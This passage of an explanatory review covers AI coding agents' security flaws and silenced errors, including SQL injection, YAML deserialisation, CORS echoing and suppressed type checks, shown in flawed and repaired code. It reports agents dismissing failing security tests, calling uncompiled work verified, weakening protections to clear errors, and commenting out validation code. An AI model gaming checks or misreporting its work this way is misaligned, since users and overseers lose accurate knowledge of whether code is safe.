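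The models often succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model, and all six did so for only 19. Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first one's code would catch more weaknesses. It might, but part of the difference is probably luck, because each model had one attempt per task and Deng and colleagues found that identical runs of a single model often give different results. Six attempts by Claude Fable 5 would also have succeeded on more tasks than one attempt did. Reaching 198 would require picking out the secure solution from the six, which a user without the hidden tests can't do.

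### Failed runs and a short reminder

The security experts read 20 failed runs per model, 120 in all, and found that the models failed in different ways. Kimi-K3 built what the description spelled out and little else. When its own tests turned up a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when a description was ambiguous, and some of its code defined a check but never called it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gaps in basic defences and often attributed failed builds to the environment. Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed because its code froze or ran far too slowly.

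The two leading models often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so most often. In SusVibes, by contrast, Compagna found that models remembered the fix. Anthropic's content-safety system also blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, which count as failures although they don't measure how securely it writes code. Twenty runs per model are enough to notice such habits but not to estimate precisely how common they are.

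Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to each task asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and reran four of the models.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | +21.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |

The share of tasks with working code barely changed. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the vulnerable share of working code fell from 72% to 47%.

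Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding, because most tasks stayed insecure. But the gains in three models suggest that much of their original shortfall had another cause. GPT-5.6-Sol evidently had the knowledge to secure many more tasks than it did unprompted.

The improvement was also generally larger for weaknesses that a local check can prevent than for those that depend on a policy. Results for memory safety, path handling and deserialisation rose to about 50% for those three models, while those for request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. A general request for security doesn't specify which data an agent should withhold.

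In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had one agent build six small web applications twice, once with a section of security requirements and once without. The versions with requirements had 24 confirmed problems, and those without had 51. Andročec generated each version only once and treats the result as preliminary.

### Two tests of whole applications

LSCBench removes code from existing projects. In two smaller studies, agents built web applications from requests that specified the features but included few instructions on how to protect them.

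Tenzai, a security company with its own AI hacking agent, gave the same three requests to Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. According to the technology blog xhack-net, it ran the test in December 2025, so the models are about a year old. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications. None was an exploitable case of SQL injection or of cross-site scripting, in which outside text runs as code in another user's browser. But one request included a feature prone to server-side request forgery, and all five agents wrote versions that were vulnerable to it. Four of the five agents also let customers order a negative number of items.

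Tenzai's explanation resembles that of Wu and colleagues. In a talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), its researchers say agents do well when a weakness has a standard, built-in protection. The agents consistently used database calls that keep outside text separate from the query. They often failed to clean text before displaying it, but the frameworks they used did that for them.

The same abstract reports that the agents handled simple permissions reasonably well but struggled with complicated ones, "despite clear and detailed guidance" in the requests, so unstated policies can't explain this result.

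Ong and Vikati (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each built the same application three times in FastAPI for Python and three times in Next.js for TypeScript, for a total of 12 applications. The researchers attacked each one with 33 scripted tests, 25 for requirements in the request and eight for protections that nobody had asked for.

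On the 25 stated requirements, scores depended far more on the framework than on the agent. Claude Code averaged 84.7% and Codex 83.3%, but both scored 92–96% on FastAPI and 73–75% on Next.js. About half of that gap came from six tests of tasks that FastAPI's ready-made components largely handle, such as checking the format of incoming data. The rest came from weaker code that the agents wrote themselves. All six Next.js applications also failed the researchers' functional check, so some of their low scores may reflect features that didn't work at all.

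Neither agent added much protection without being asked. No application limited repeated login attempts, and nine of the 12 accepted a one-character password. All 12 did block path traversal. Ong and Vikati point out that many companies limit login attempts in a separate layer in front of the application, so leaving that limit out of the code isn't always a mistake.

Both studies are too small to rank the agents. Tenzai found between 13 and 16 vulnerabilities per agent, and its researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that there was no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*). Claude Code's scores on Next.js ranged from 60% to 92% across three identical attempts, a 32-point range that is much larger than its 1.4-point overall lead over Codex.

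Unanimous results are more informative, but they still leave a wide range of possible rates. If the runs were independent, five failures out of five would rule out a true failure rate below about 55% at 95% confidence. No SQL injection in 15 applications would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 18%. The real runs share models and requests, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Another vendor, Xint, had results similar to Tenzai's on injection. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* describes Xint's study, which found 434 flaws in a handful of AI-built or AI-modified applications. The most common were missing limits on resource use (93) and faulty permissions (88), and very few were injection flaws.

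However, Deng and colleagues found injection flaws in 54% of their 200 live applications, and in LSCBench agents wrote working and secure code on only 19.4% of the SQL injection tasks. The studies differ in almost every respect, including the models, but one plausible reason for the different results is what the agent starts from. An agent that begins a small application with a modern framework gets safe database calls and safe page display with almost no extra work. It gets less help when it has to fit code into an older project or keep changing an application for weeks.

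## SQL injection, insecure deserialisation and over-permissive CORS settings

Coding agents rarely introduce SQL injection flaws in small new applications, but when they rebuild part of an older project that once had such a flaw, most of their working code has it again. Researchers have measured insecure deserialisation less often, and over-permissive CORS settings hardly at all. For all three flaws, the vulnerable code and the fixed version differ by a few lines and work the same way for an ordinary user.

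### Joined and parameterised queries

Most web applications keep their data in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. SQL injection (CWE-89) becomes possible when a program builds such a command by joining outside text to its own:

```python
def find_notes(db, owner):                         # flawed
    query = "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = '" + owner + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

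def find_notes(db, owner):                         # repaired
    query = "SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner,)).fetchall()
```

With the name `ana`, both versions return Ana's notes. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark ends the name early in the flawed version, and the database treats the rest as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row and the function returns everybody's notes. The repaired version is a parameterised query, in which the question mark is a placeholder and the program supplies the value separately. The database therefore looks for a user whose name is the entire input and finds nobody.

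A functional test with an ordinary name passes on both the safe and the flawed version. A test with the name O'Brien would fail on the flawed version because the apostrophe leaves the query malformed, but few tests include such a name. Doubling every quotation mark in the input lets the O'Brien test pass and stops this particular attack, but it doesn't protect numeric values, which SQL writes without quotation marks.

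*A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark of code generation in whole repositories, includes a search feature whose original code inserted the user's text directly into the SQL query. One model's answer did the same, so the search worked but was still open to SQL injection. Another answer used a placeholder in the query, which returned the same posts safely. A third was a malformed patch that didn't fit the repository, and it was the only one of the three in which a user would have noticed a problem.

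### Why the figures for SQL injection disagree

Basic and Giaretta (2026) reviewed 102 studies of language models and code security in *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*. Of the 21 that recorded weaknesses in generated code, 17 reported some form of injection and nine listed SQL injection by its CWE number. They declined to compare the rates because the tasks, datasets and set-ups differed too much, and they excluded studies centred on agents. The newer measurements differ just as much in these respects, but some of the differences help explain the results.

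The lowest rates of SQL injection come from short, self-contained tasks. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared snippets from nine open-weight models with answers on Stack Overflow. No model joined user input directly into the query text, while 12% of the human answers did. That 12% is only one or two answers, and popular answers can be many years old. The task was only to write a database query with user input, so the risky step was hard to overlook. Rashidi searched the code for text patterns, which can show that a placeholder is present but not that every outside value goes through one.

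The programming language may matter too. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports safer SQL in JavaScript snippets than in Python ones. Snippets that connected to a database often had a hardcoded password, so code with a safe query could still contain a different vulnerability.

Agents also tend to avoid SQL injection in small new applications. Amplifying's *ai security decisions*, a summary of the experiment by Ong and Vikati, lists parameterised queries in all six Next.js applications. In the FastAPI ones, both agents chose the same object-relational mapper, a library that builds queries from ordinary program code and normally passes values separately from the SQL. Safe framework defaults can't fully explain these results, because Next.js has no database layer of its own. The agents evidently tend to parameterise queries they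 write from scratch.

| Source | Code tested | Result for SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Rashidi | Single snippets | No joined queries in at least 40 samples |
| Veracode, October 2026 | Single functions | 16.3% failed |
| Amplifying | 12 small new applications | Parameterised queries or a mapper in all 12 |
| Tenzai | 15 small new applications | No exploitable case |
| Wu and colleagues | Parts of older projects that once had the flaw | 76% of working code vulnerable |

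The last row covers 144 attempts across eight vulnerabilities. About 118 produced working code, and about 90 of those were still open to injection. In a large project, the surrounding code may pass in a SQL fragment built by another function, and an agent that follows the existing design will insert it into its own query.

Deng and colleagues found injection flaws in 54% of the live applications they examined, but that figure covers every kind of injection. Of the 199 flaws, 95 were in code that runs in the browser, where the usual problem is cross-site scripting, and they give no separate count for SQL. So although 54% looks closer to the last row than to the others, it conflicts less with Tenzai's clean result on SQL than that suggests.

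*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 17 of the code scanner Semgrep's findings, or 2.0%, were SQL injection. This percentage does not measure how many pull requests or database queries had the flaw. The same scan found 110 cases of operating-system command injection, which also comes from joining outside text to a command.

### What a placeholder can't carry

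A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column or table, or for a keyword such as `DESC`. Applications need these whenever a user can choose how to sort a list:

```python
def list_notes(db, owner, sort):                   # flawed
    query = f"SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = ? ORDER BY {sort}"
    return db.execute(query, (owner,)).fetchall()

SORTABLE = {"title", "created"}

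def list_notes(db, owner, sort):                   # repaired
    if sort not in SORTABLE:
        raise ValueError("cannot sort by that column")
    query = f"SELECT title FROM notes WHERE owner = ? ORDER BY {sort}"
    return db.execute(query, (owner,)).fetchall()
```

The obvious way to parameterise a sort column is to write `ORDER BY ?` and supply the column name as a value. In SQLite, this raises no error, but it sorts every row by the same fixed string, which leaves the list unsorted. A functional test for sorting would then fail. The quickest way to make it pass is to paste the column name into the query, so the test can lead an agent to replace a safe query with one that is open to SQL injection.

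If a query sorts by a column name that the user supplies and the code doesn't check it, an attacker can send an expression instead and infer hidden data from the order of the returned rows. The fix checks the name against a fixed list before using it. The vulnerable and fixed versions both build the query by joining text, and both contain a placeholder, so a reviewer who looks for either sign will misjudge one of them.

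Mature projects often parameterise ordinary values already, so their remaining injection flaws may more often involve column names or sort orders, which can't be passed as parameters. This could partly explain the high rate in Wu and colleagues' tasks, but they don't report how many of the eight cases were of this kind.

### Loaders that let data choose the class

Programs often save objects, such as a user's settings, as text or bytes and rebuild them later. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. Some formats hold only plain data. Others also record which class, or kind of object, the program should create, and a loader that follows such instructions gives control to whoever wrote the file. This is insecure deserialisation, CWE-502. In Python, with settings in the YAML text format, the flaw and its repair look like this:

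```python
def load_settings(upload):                         # flawed
    return yaml.load(upload, Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader)

def load_settings(upload):                         # repaired
    return yaml.safe_load(upload)
```

A YAML file can put a tag in front of a value to name its type. The unsafe loader creates whatever Python object the tag names and can call functions in the process. The safe loader builds only basic types, such as text, numbers, lists and mappings (sets of named values), and raises an error on any other tag. An ordinary settings file has no special tags, so both loaders return the same mapping and a functional test passes with either.

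Checking the result after loading the file doesn't help, even if the program rejects anything that isn't a mapping, because the loader has already created the object and run any code attached to its creation.

Python's pickle format is unsafe for untrusted data because a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include a call to any function the program can import. The usual fix is to switch to a plain format such as JSON. Java's built-in object streams name the classes to create. An attacker doesn't need to supply new code, because the program's libraries often contain classes, called gadgets, that can do harm in combination. A Java program that has to keep the format can use a filter that admits only listed classes.

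### Thirty-three checks and four attacks

Kimi-K3 took great care when it rebuilt a YAML importer for Wu and colleagues, but it did not test the importer with a malicious file. The importer was part of a Java platform for storing other programs' settings. The missing class that the agent had to rebuild exported a group of settings as a zip archive of YAML files and imported such archives again. Its 208-line specification stated that the text of each file "is parsed as YAML into a mapping" and left the choice of parser settings to the agent.

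Kimi-K3's 207-line class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, although the agent had checked its work at length. Kimi-K3 had no network access to download the project's libraries, so it found stored copies and compiled the whole project against those. Its own test, which used simple stand-ins for the database, showed that a corrupt archive would have been reported as a successful import with zero entries. Kimi-K3 changed how the class opened archives and submitted once all 33 checks passed. The work took about 19 minutes.

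The security tests failed because of one line, shown here with its repair:

```java
Object data = new Yaml().load(text);                          // flawed
Object data = new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text);     // repaired
```

The parser, a library called SnakeYAML, created an object of any Java class named by a tag in the uploaded file. Three of the four security tests uploaded archives whose tags named classes that write files, and each left a marker file on the server. One of the three used a longer spelling of the tag, which a simple search for the short spelling would have missed. The fourth test's tags made the server contact an address that the testers controlled.

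Four of the six models chose the unsafe parser. Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 wrote the same call and failed the same four tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote that call, but its file never compiled because the code used a method that doesn't exist. The model attributed the failed build to the missing network, reread its code and reported the work as verified. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe constructor and passed every test.

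The library's version matters here, as it did for Python's *tarfile*. SnakeYAML has refused such tags by default since version 2.0, so the project must have used an older release. The short call would have been safe with version 2.0 or later.

### How common the deserialisation flaw is

For the seven deserialisation vulnerabilities in their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that 96.8% of attempts worked, the highest share among the eight vulnerability families, but only 19.0% were also secure. Each model produced between two and seven secure solutions in 21 attempts. Loading a file takes one call, which nearly always works, and in older Java and Python libraries the shortest call was often unsafe. In SQL, the safe query is barely longer than the unsafe one, and most current tutorials teach the safe version.

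Insecure deserialisation appears to be much rarer in the applications that people build with agents. OWASP files it under data integrity failures, a category that made up only 12 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed and affected 6% of the applications they studied. The programming language probably explains much of the difference. These applications mostly use JavaScript and TypeScript and exchange data as JSON, and the standard JSON parser creates only plain data. Of the seven cases in LSCBench, four are in Java, two in PHP and one in Python.

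Other evidence shows only that the flaw occurs. Basic and Giaretta's review includes 21 studies of generated code, eight of which list it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) mentions it, without a count, among the results of an automated scan of seven early prototypes.

### Origins, credentials and echoed headers

CORS settings relax a browser's default rule that a page from one origin can't read responses from another. Without that rule, any page a person visited could use their login to read their email. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so `https://app.example.com` and `https://api.example.com` are different origins, as are `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:8000` on a programmer's own machine.

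A server can make exceptions through headers, which are short lines sent with its response. `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` specifies the origin whose pages may read the response, or `*` to allow any origin. `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true` extends the permission to requests that carry cookies or other login details. Before some requests, the browser sends a preflight request to check whether the server will accept the real one.

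Browsers reject a wildcard CORS origin for requests with credentials, so a wildcard alone exposes only what the server would show to a visitor who hasn't logged in. That is fine for public data. But some internal company servers have no login because outsiders can't reach them, and a wildcard there might let an outside page open in an employee's browser read the server's contents.

Echoing is worse. The server copies the origin from each request into its response:

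```python
@app.after_request                                 # flawed
def add_cors(response):
    origin = request.headers.get("Origin")
    if origin:
        response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = origin
        response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"
    return response

ALLOWED = {"https://app.example.com"}

@app.after_request                                 # repaired
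def add_cors(response):
    response.headers.add("Vary", "Origin")
    origin = request.headers.get("Origin")
    if origin in ALLOWED:
        response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = origin
        response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"
    return response
```

The flawed response names a specific origin, so the browser's ban on wildcards doesn't apply, and every website gets permission to read data with the user's login. The repaired version gives that permission only to listed origins, and its `Vary` line stops caches from reusing one origin's response for another. Some browsers limit the damage by withholding cookies from requests that another site starts. But an application whose pages and server are on different sites needs CORS, and if it relies on cookies, it also has to turn that protection off.

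This mistake occurs in released software. According to a record in the vulnerability database GCVE, the storage server RustFS echoed any origin and allowed credentials whenever its operator had not configured a list of allowed origins. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects AI agents, includes a related risk because its website falls back to a more permissive policy if the configured origin is unreadable. Both systems could have restricted access when the setting was missing or broken.

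### Why the loose setting looks like a fix

During development, a web application's pages and server usually run on different ports. These are different origins, so the first request often fails, and the browser reports little more than "Failed to fetch". *OpenAgenet* calls this error opaque and lists what to check, including the address, the certificate, the proxy, the preflight response and the allowed origins. Allowing every origin takes one line of code and removes the error if CORS was the cause.

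When a login is added later and the page starts to send cookies, the browser rejects the wildcard and the same error returns. Echoing the request's origin removes the error again. Trial and error leads towards loose settings because a setting that is too strict breaks the page immediately, while one that is too loose causes no symptoms.

Functional tests don't correct this. Most call the server directly, without a browser to enforce CORS. A test in a real browser, run from a page on a listed origin, also passes on both versions above, so only a test that sends a request from an unlisted origin can distinguish them.

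Deng and colleagues use the term "function-fix side effects" for cases in which an agent removes a visible error by weakening a protection, and they give a failed CORS preflight as an example. They attribute 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they studied to such fixes and rate 77% of those as high or critical. When they replayed nine cases with a short request and a mid-range model, the vulnerability came back in 13 of 27 runs. They don't say how many of these cases involved CORS.

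### Thin evidence on CORS rates

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often coding agents make CORS too permissive. CWE-942, the catalogue entry for the flaw, isn't among the 24 weakness types in LSCBench.

Rashidi has the most direct figures, which cover single snippets from models without a harness. A wildcard CORS origin appeared in 32% of the model samples (13 of 41) and 25% of the human answers (6 of 24), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Rashidi's discussion wrongly states that people used the wildcard more often. The model-generated answer it prints as the safer example also allows every origin, though a comment in the answer advises restricting the list for production.

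The true rate could be higher than 32%, because a search for an asterisk can miss permissive defaults. Two common libraries, Flask-CORS and the `cors` package for Express, allow every origin unless the programmer gives them a list of allowed origins.

Ong and Vikati's request named the one origin that the server should allow and stated that others should receive no CORS headers, so the agents had to implement a policy rather than choose one. On FastAPI, Claude Code and Codex used the same ready-made component. On Next.js, Claude Code set the headers by hand in all three applications, while Amplifying lists Codex's CORS as broken in two of three. "Broken" may mean too strict, so these two cases aren't necessarily security flaws.

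Models seem able to repair the setting when someone points it out. Rashidi also gave seven models short programs with a known flaw and asked for a fix. All seven replaced the CORS wildcard, and 27 of 28 attempts to repair a SQL query built by joining strings succeeded. For unsafe deserialisation in Python, only two of four attempts succeeded. Each program was tiny and had a single flaw, so the results are weak evidence of whether an agent would notice the same flaw in a large project.

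### Wider permissions in infrastructure code

There is better data on a related habit, granting more access as a system grows. Infrastructure code describes servers, networks and access rights in files that a tool such as Terraform uses to set them up. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 infrastructure-code pull requests from public GitHub projects. Language models labelled the type of change in most of them, and the researchers checked samples of the labels.

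When agents extended an existing setup with new resources, 24.1% of their pull requests broadened permissions. The share was 10.5% when they created a new setup and 10.4% when they modified existing settings. But the researchers don't give a matching figure for extensions by people. Their human comparison covers pull requests of all types:

| Who wrote the pull request | Share that broadened permissions |
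|---|---|
| Agents, visible only from traces in the commits | 14.2% |
| Agents, openly identified | 9.5% |
| People, with no trace of an agent | 9.8% |

After allowing for labelling errors, Barrak and colleagues could not establish that either group of agents differed from people. Wider permissions are also often correct. For example, a new service that reads from a storage folder needs permission to do so. The label records any increase in access, whether or not it was necessary.

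Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala's *Trust but Verify?* comes closer to counting over-permissive settings. It used two language models to examine configuration files, scripts and similar high-risk files from 4,022 agent pull requests. The models gave 8,701 warnings, including 835 about excessive privilege and 153 about overly open network access. CORS wasn't one of the categories, and the study had no comparison group of pull requests written by people.

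## Silent type errors and switched-off checks

A program can pass a value of the wrong type around for months without an error. Sometimes a tool reports the mistake, and the agent removes the warning without fixing the cause. Agents seem to do this more than people. In one set of TypeScript pull requests, agents added the keyword `any`, which turns off type checking for a value, nine times as often as people did on average. Few counts exist for most other ways of silencing a check.

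### Checking types before and during a run

With static typing, a tool checks a program's types before it runs and reports mismatches. With run-time typing, the language checks a value's type only when the program uses the value, so a mistake on a line that never runs goes unreported. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) note in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* that static typing catches errors early, while run-time typing makes it faster to write a first version. Many projects mix the two, for example by running a static checker such as mypy on Python code. TypeScript is JavaScript with declared types, which its compiler checks and then deletes, so nothing checks incoming data against those types while the program runs.

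### How a wrong type stays silent

Some languages convert values automatically. In JavaScript, `"2" + 1` gives the text `"21"`. Python raises an error when code adds text to a number, but `"2" * 3` gives `"222"`.

Missing values can also go unnoticed. Suppose a Python function returns `None` when it finds no notes, but its callers expect an empty list. A caller that loops over the result crashes, but one that only checks `if notes:` behaves the same either way. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash of this sort in code from ChatGPT, with the error "firstBatch.items is not iterable". ChatGPT proposed checking that the items existed and formed a list. If such a check just skips the bad batch, the program silently loses data instead of crashing.

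Identifiers cause trouble when one part of a program stores them as text and another as numbers. Python considers `42` and `"42"` unequal and raises no error when code compares them. In this example, a web form sends the numbers of archived notes as text:

```python
def archived_ids(values: list[str]) -> set[int]:   # flawed
    return set(values)

def archived_ids(values: list[str]) -> set[int]:   # repaired
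    return {int(v) for v in values}

def test_archived_ids():                           # passes on both
    assert len(archived_ids(["17", "42"])) == 2

def visible(notes, archived):                      # a later caller
    return [n for n in notes if n.id not in archived]
```

The flawed function returns two identifiers as strings, and its test passes because it only checks how many there are. Later, somebody writes `visible` to hide archived notes. The database supplies each `n.id` as a number, which never matches a string, so the archived notes stay on the screen. A test of `visible` would also pass if it used made-up notes with string identifiers.

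Developers rarely report type errors in AI-generated code. Tufano and colleagues searched for commits in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, read conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use such tools. Type errors came up seven times in 230 commits, eight times in 453 exchanges and five times in 185 interview passages. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed and traced to the AI, so they provide little information about silent ones.

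### Turning off the type checker

A type checker would catch the flawed `archived_ids`, because the function declares that it returns numbers and actually returns text. The agent could convert the values. It could also add a comment:

```python
    return set(values)  # type: ignore
```

The checker now skips that line. The tests still pass, and the archived notes still appear.

TypeScript has several ways to do the same thing. Declaring a value as `any` exempts it from checking. A forced cast, written `as`, makes the compiler treat a value as a given type without checking that it is one. An exclamation mark after a value, called a non-null assertion, makes the compiler assume that the value isn't missing. Here is a forced cast on data from a server, with its repair:

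```typescript
interface Note { id: number; title: string }

const note = (await response.json()) as Note;      // flawed

function isNote(x: any): x is Note {               // repaired
  return typeof x?.id === "number" && typeof x?.title === "string";
}
const data: unknown = await response.json();
if (!isNote(data)) throw new Error("not a note");
```

If the server sends the identifier as text, the flawed version accepts it and a later comparison with a number fails silently, whereas the repaired version stops immediately.

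The repair itself uses `any`, which is reasonable because the function's job is to find out what the value is. `any` is also common while a project moves from JavaScript to TypeScript one file at a time. A cast is fine when the programmer has already checked the value in a way the compiler can't follow. A `type: ignore` comment makes sense when the checker is wrong or a library has faulty declarations. Preferably, the comment gives the specific error code and a reason.

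Type checkers sometimes reject code that would run correctly. *Opera* (2026), a framework in which a critic comments on a coding agent's work, gives an example from Proton Mail's web client. The compiler reported two errors in a small helper. The agent fixed one, then drifted into searching other files. The second error arose because the code looked up ordinary text in a list whose type allowed only label names. The critic suggested declaring the list as plain text for the lookup. This loosens the type but doesn't hide a bug, because every label name is text.

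*CodeCureAgent* (2025), a system that handles warnings from code scanners, requires its agent to decide whether a warning is genuine before silencing it. The agent is also instructed to prefer a comment on a single line to a class-wide setting, which could hide warnings about code added later.

Suppressions can be the right answer to most of the type errors in a project. In *AgenticTyper*, Pohle (2026) had agents add type information to two old JavaScript systems without changing what the programs did. The compiler initially reported 633 type errors. On average over three runs, the agents left 383 suppression comments that Pohle counts as necessary and 26 that better tracing of the cause would have avoided. The comments marked real bugs for a person to review and explained harmless oddities. Suppressions are much harder to justify when the agent is allowed to change what the program does.

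Agents may be more likely to suppress a type error when they find it late. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask framework, found in his own tests that the agent got the code running first and ran the type check only afterwards. By then the feature appears to work, and the type error is the only thing keeping the agent from finishing the task.

### Exceptions that disappear

When an operation fails, most modern languages raise an exception, which stops the program unless a handler catches it. A handler can recover from the failure, or it can discard the error and carry on:

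```python
def load_notes(path):                              # flawed
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        return []

def load_notes(path):                              # repaired
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return []                                  # new user, no file yet
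```

Both versions load a healthy file and return an empty list for a new user. If the file is damaged, the flawed version also returns an empty list, and the next save may overwrite recoverable notes. The repaired version still discards an exception, but only the one whose meaning is known.

In a blunter example from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a function tries to save data, catches the failure, logs it and returns the status "ok". Any program that relies on this status will treat the lost data as saved.

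Tests seldom run the error-handling code that agents write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests missed 81% of the Python lines agents added inside error-handling blocks, compared with 63% of the lines that simply assign a value. In Java, tests missed 86% of the error-handling lines, but the sample was only 43 lines.

### From a type fault to a security fault

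If the list of archived notes were a list of banned users, the same mismatch between text and numbers would let every banned user back in. A discarded exception can do similar damage when it comes from a login check:

```python
def user_id_from(token):                           # flawed
    try:
        return verify(token).user_id
    except Exception:
        return None

def user_id_from(token):                           # repaired
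    return verify(token).user_id                   # a bad token ends the request

def can_read(note, user_id):                       # same in both
    return note.owner_id == user_id
```

`verify` checks the token that proves someone has logged in, and raises an exception if the token is forged or expired. The flawed version turns that exception into `None`. Suppose the database also stores `None` as the owner of a note whose author has deleted their account. `can_read` then compares `None` with `None`, and because they are equal, it lets someone who never logged in read the note.

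The obvious tests all pass. The owner can read the note, another user can't, and a forged token fails on any note that has an owner. A type checker would report the fault if `user_id_from` were declared to return a number, but a `type: ignore` comment on the `return None` line would suppress that warning. An agent might well add the handler to stop bad tokens from crashing the page, which would make it one of the "function-fix side effects" that Deng and colleagues counted, in which removing a visible error weakens a protection.

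### Agents compared with people

Two studies compare agents with people directly.

| Source | What it counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | `any` additions per type-related pull request | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Parris | Exception-handling failures in 955 files | 263 | 185 |
| Parris | Ambiguous empty return values in 955 files | 30 | 32 |

Lee and colleagues used text patterns and then GPT-4o to select type-related TypeScript changes from a public collection of pull requests made by five agents and by people. This left 545 changes from agents and 269 from people. Agents used more forced casts and non-null assertions than people did. Among the agents, Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

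The ninefold gap is between averages, so it doesn't mean a given agent pull request is nine times as likely to contain an `any`. Lee and colleagues put the gap at only about a third of a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of around six. With averages this low, a few pull requests with very many additions probably account for much of the difference. The counts are per pull request, so larger changes would raise them. Agents also used more of every advanced type feature the researchers tracked, including the safe ones, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 different features per pull request against 2.7 for people. Part of the excess may therefore come from agents writing more type-heavy code in general.

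Lee and colleagues found that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. For people's pull requests, the figures were 25.3% and 2.6%, so nearly three-quarters apparently had no decision yet. Among pull requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people. Lee and colleagues were surprised by the agents' higher overall acceptance rate and suggest that type problems may be slipping through review, but the rates among decided requests make this doubtful.

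Parris scanned files from agent pull requests and files from people, matched by language and size, for code that hides its own failures. Agents' files had 1.4 times as many exception-handling failures, the same ratio as in an earlier comparison of 300 files per group with a different set of human files. In both comparisons, agents and people had about the same results for ambiguous empty values, such as a `None` that could mean "nothing found" or "something broke". Parris built the scanner to test the idea that AI-generated code fails quietly, and it flags suspicious patterns rather than confirmed bugs. The similar results for empty values are some reassurance that the scanner isn't simply biased against agents' code.

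The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which has no human comparison. The study ran code checkers on the files before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. The commits added 41,374 broad exception handlers, the most common problem found in Python code, at 14.9% of the total. This number overstates how many handlers hide errors, because it includes those that catch everything and then record the error. In one case that did hide errors, Claude Code added a handler to the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that silently ignored any failure to load a file. A fix followed within hours. Of the problems of all kinds that the study tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. However, the AI commits removed slightly more maintainability problems, the category that includes broad handlers, than they added.

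Pohle counted 409 suppression comments across two systems. This is the only count, and no study seems to have compared how often agents and people write them. The agent pull requests behind the `any` figures date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### An agent that commented out the problem

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 user reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models for cases in which coding assistants did harm during ordinary work. Three language models narrowed the reports to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of these 547 as high or critical in severity. The most common failure, in 221 reports, was breaking an explicit instruction or limit. Destructive actions, such as deleting working code, came next with 134.

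Thirteen reports involved what Al Hasan and Biswas call evasive repair, in which an agent clears a warning, error or failing test by hiding the failure. In one, a user asked the agent to resolve type mismatches, and it commented out the validation code that was producing the errors and left notes to finish the work later. It then admitted to "taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues". Al Hasan and Biswas rated the incident medium severity and elsewhere describe the disabled code as security logic, so silencing the type errors may also have removed a protection.

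Thirteen of 547 reported failures is 2.4%, but Al Hasan and Biswas have no count of the tasks that went well, so they can't estimate how often agents do this. Public reports also favour dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, which users will probably complain about. When a type error disappears, the user may think the agent fixed it and not report anything.

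## How often agents break project conventions

A convention applies only to the project that adopted it, whereas type errors and security flaws are faults in almost any project. In the broadest test so far, agents fixed most of the bugs but broke 43% of the project rules that applied. A large share of the violations involved paperwork rules, especially those on disclosing AI use. Agents also often break rules about error handling, compatibility and releasing resources, which affect how the program behaves.

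### From contributor guide to checker

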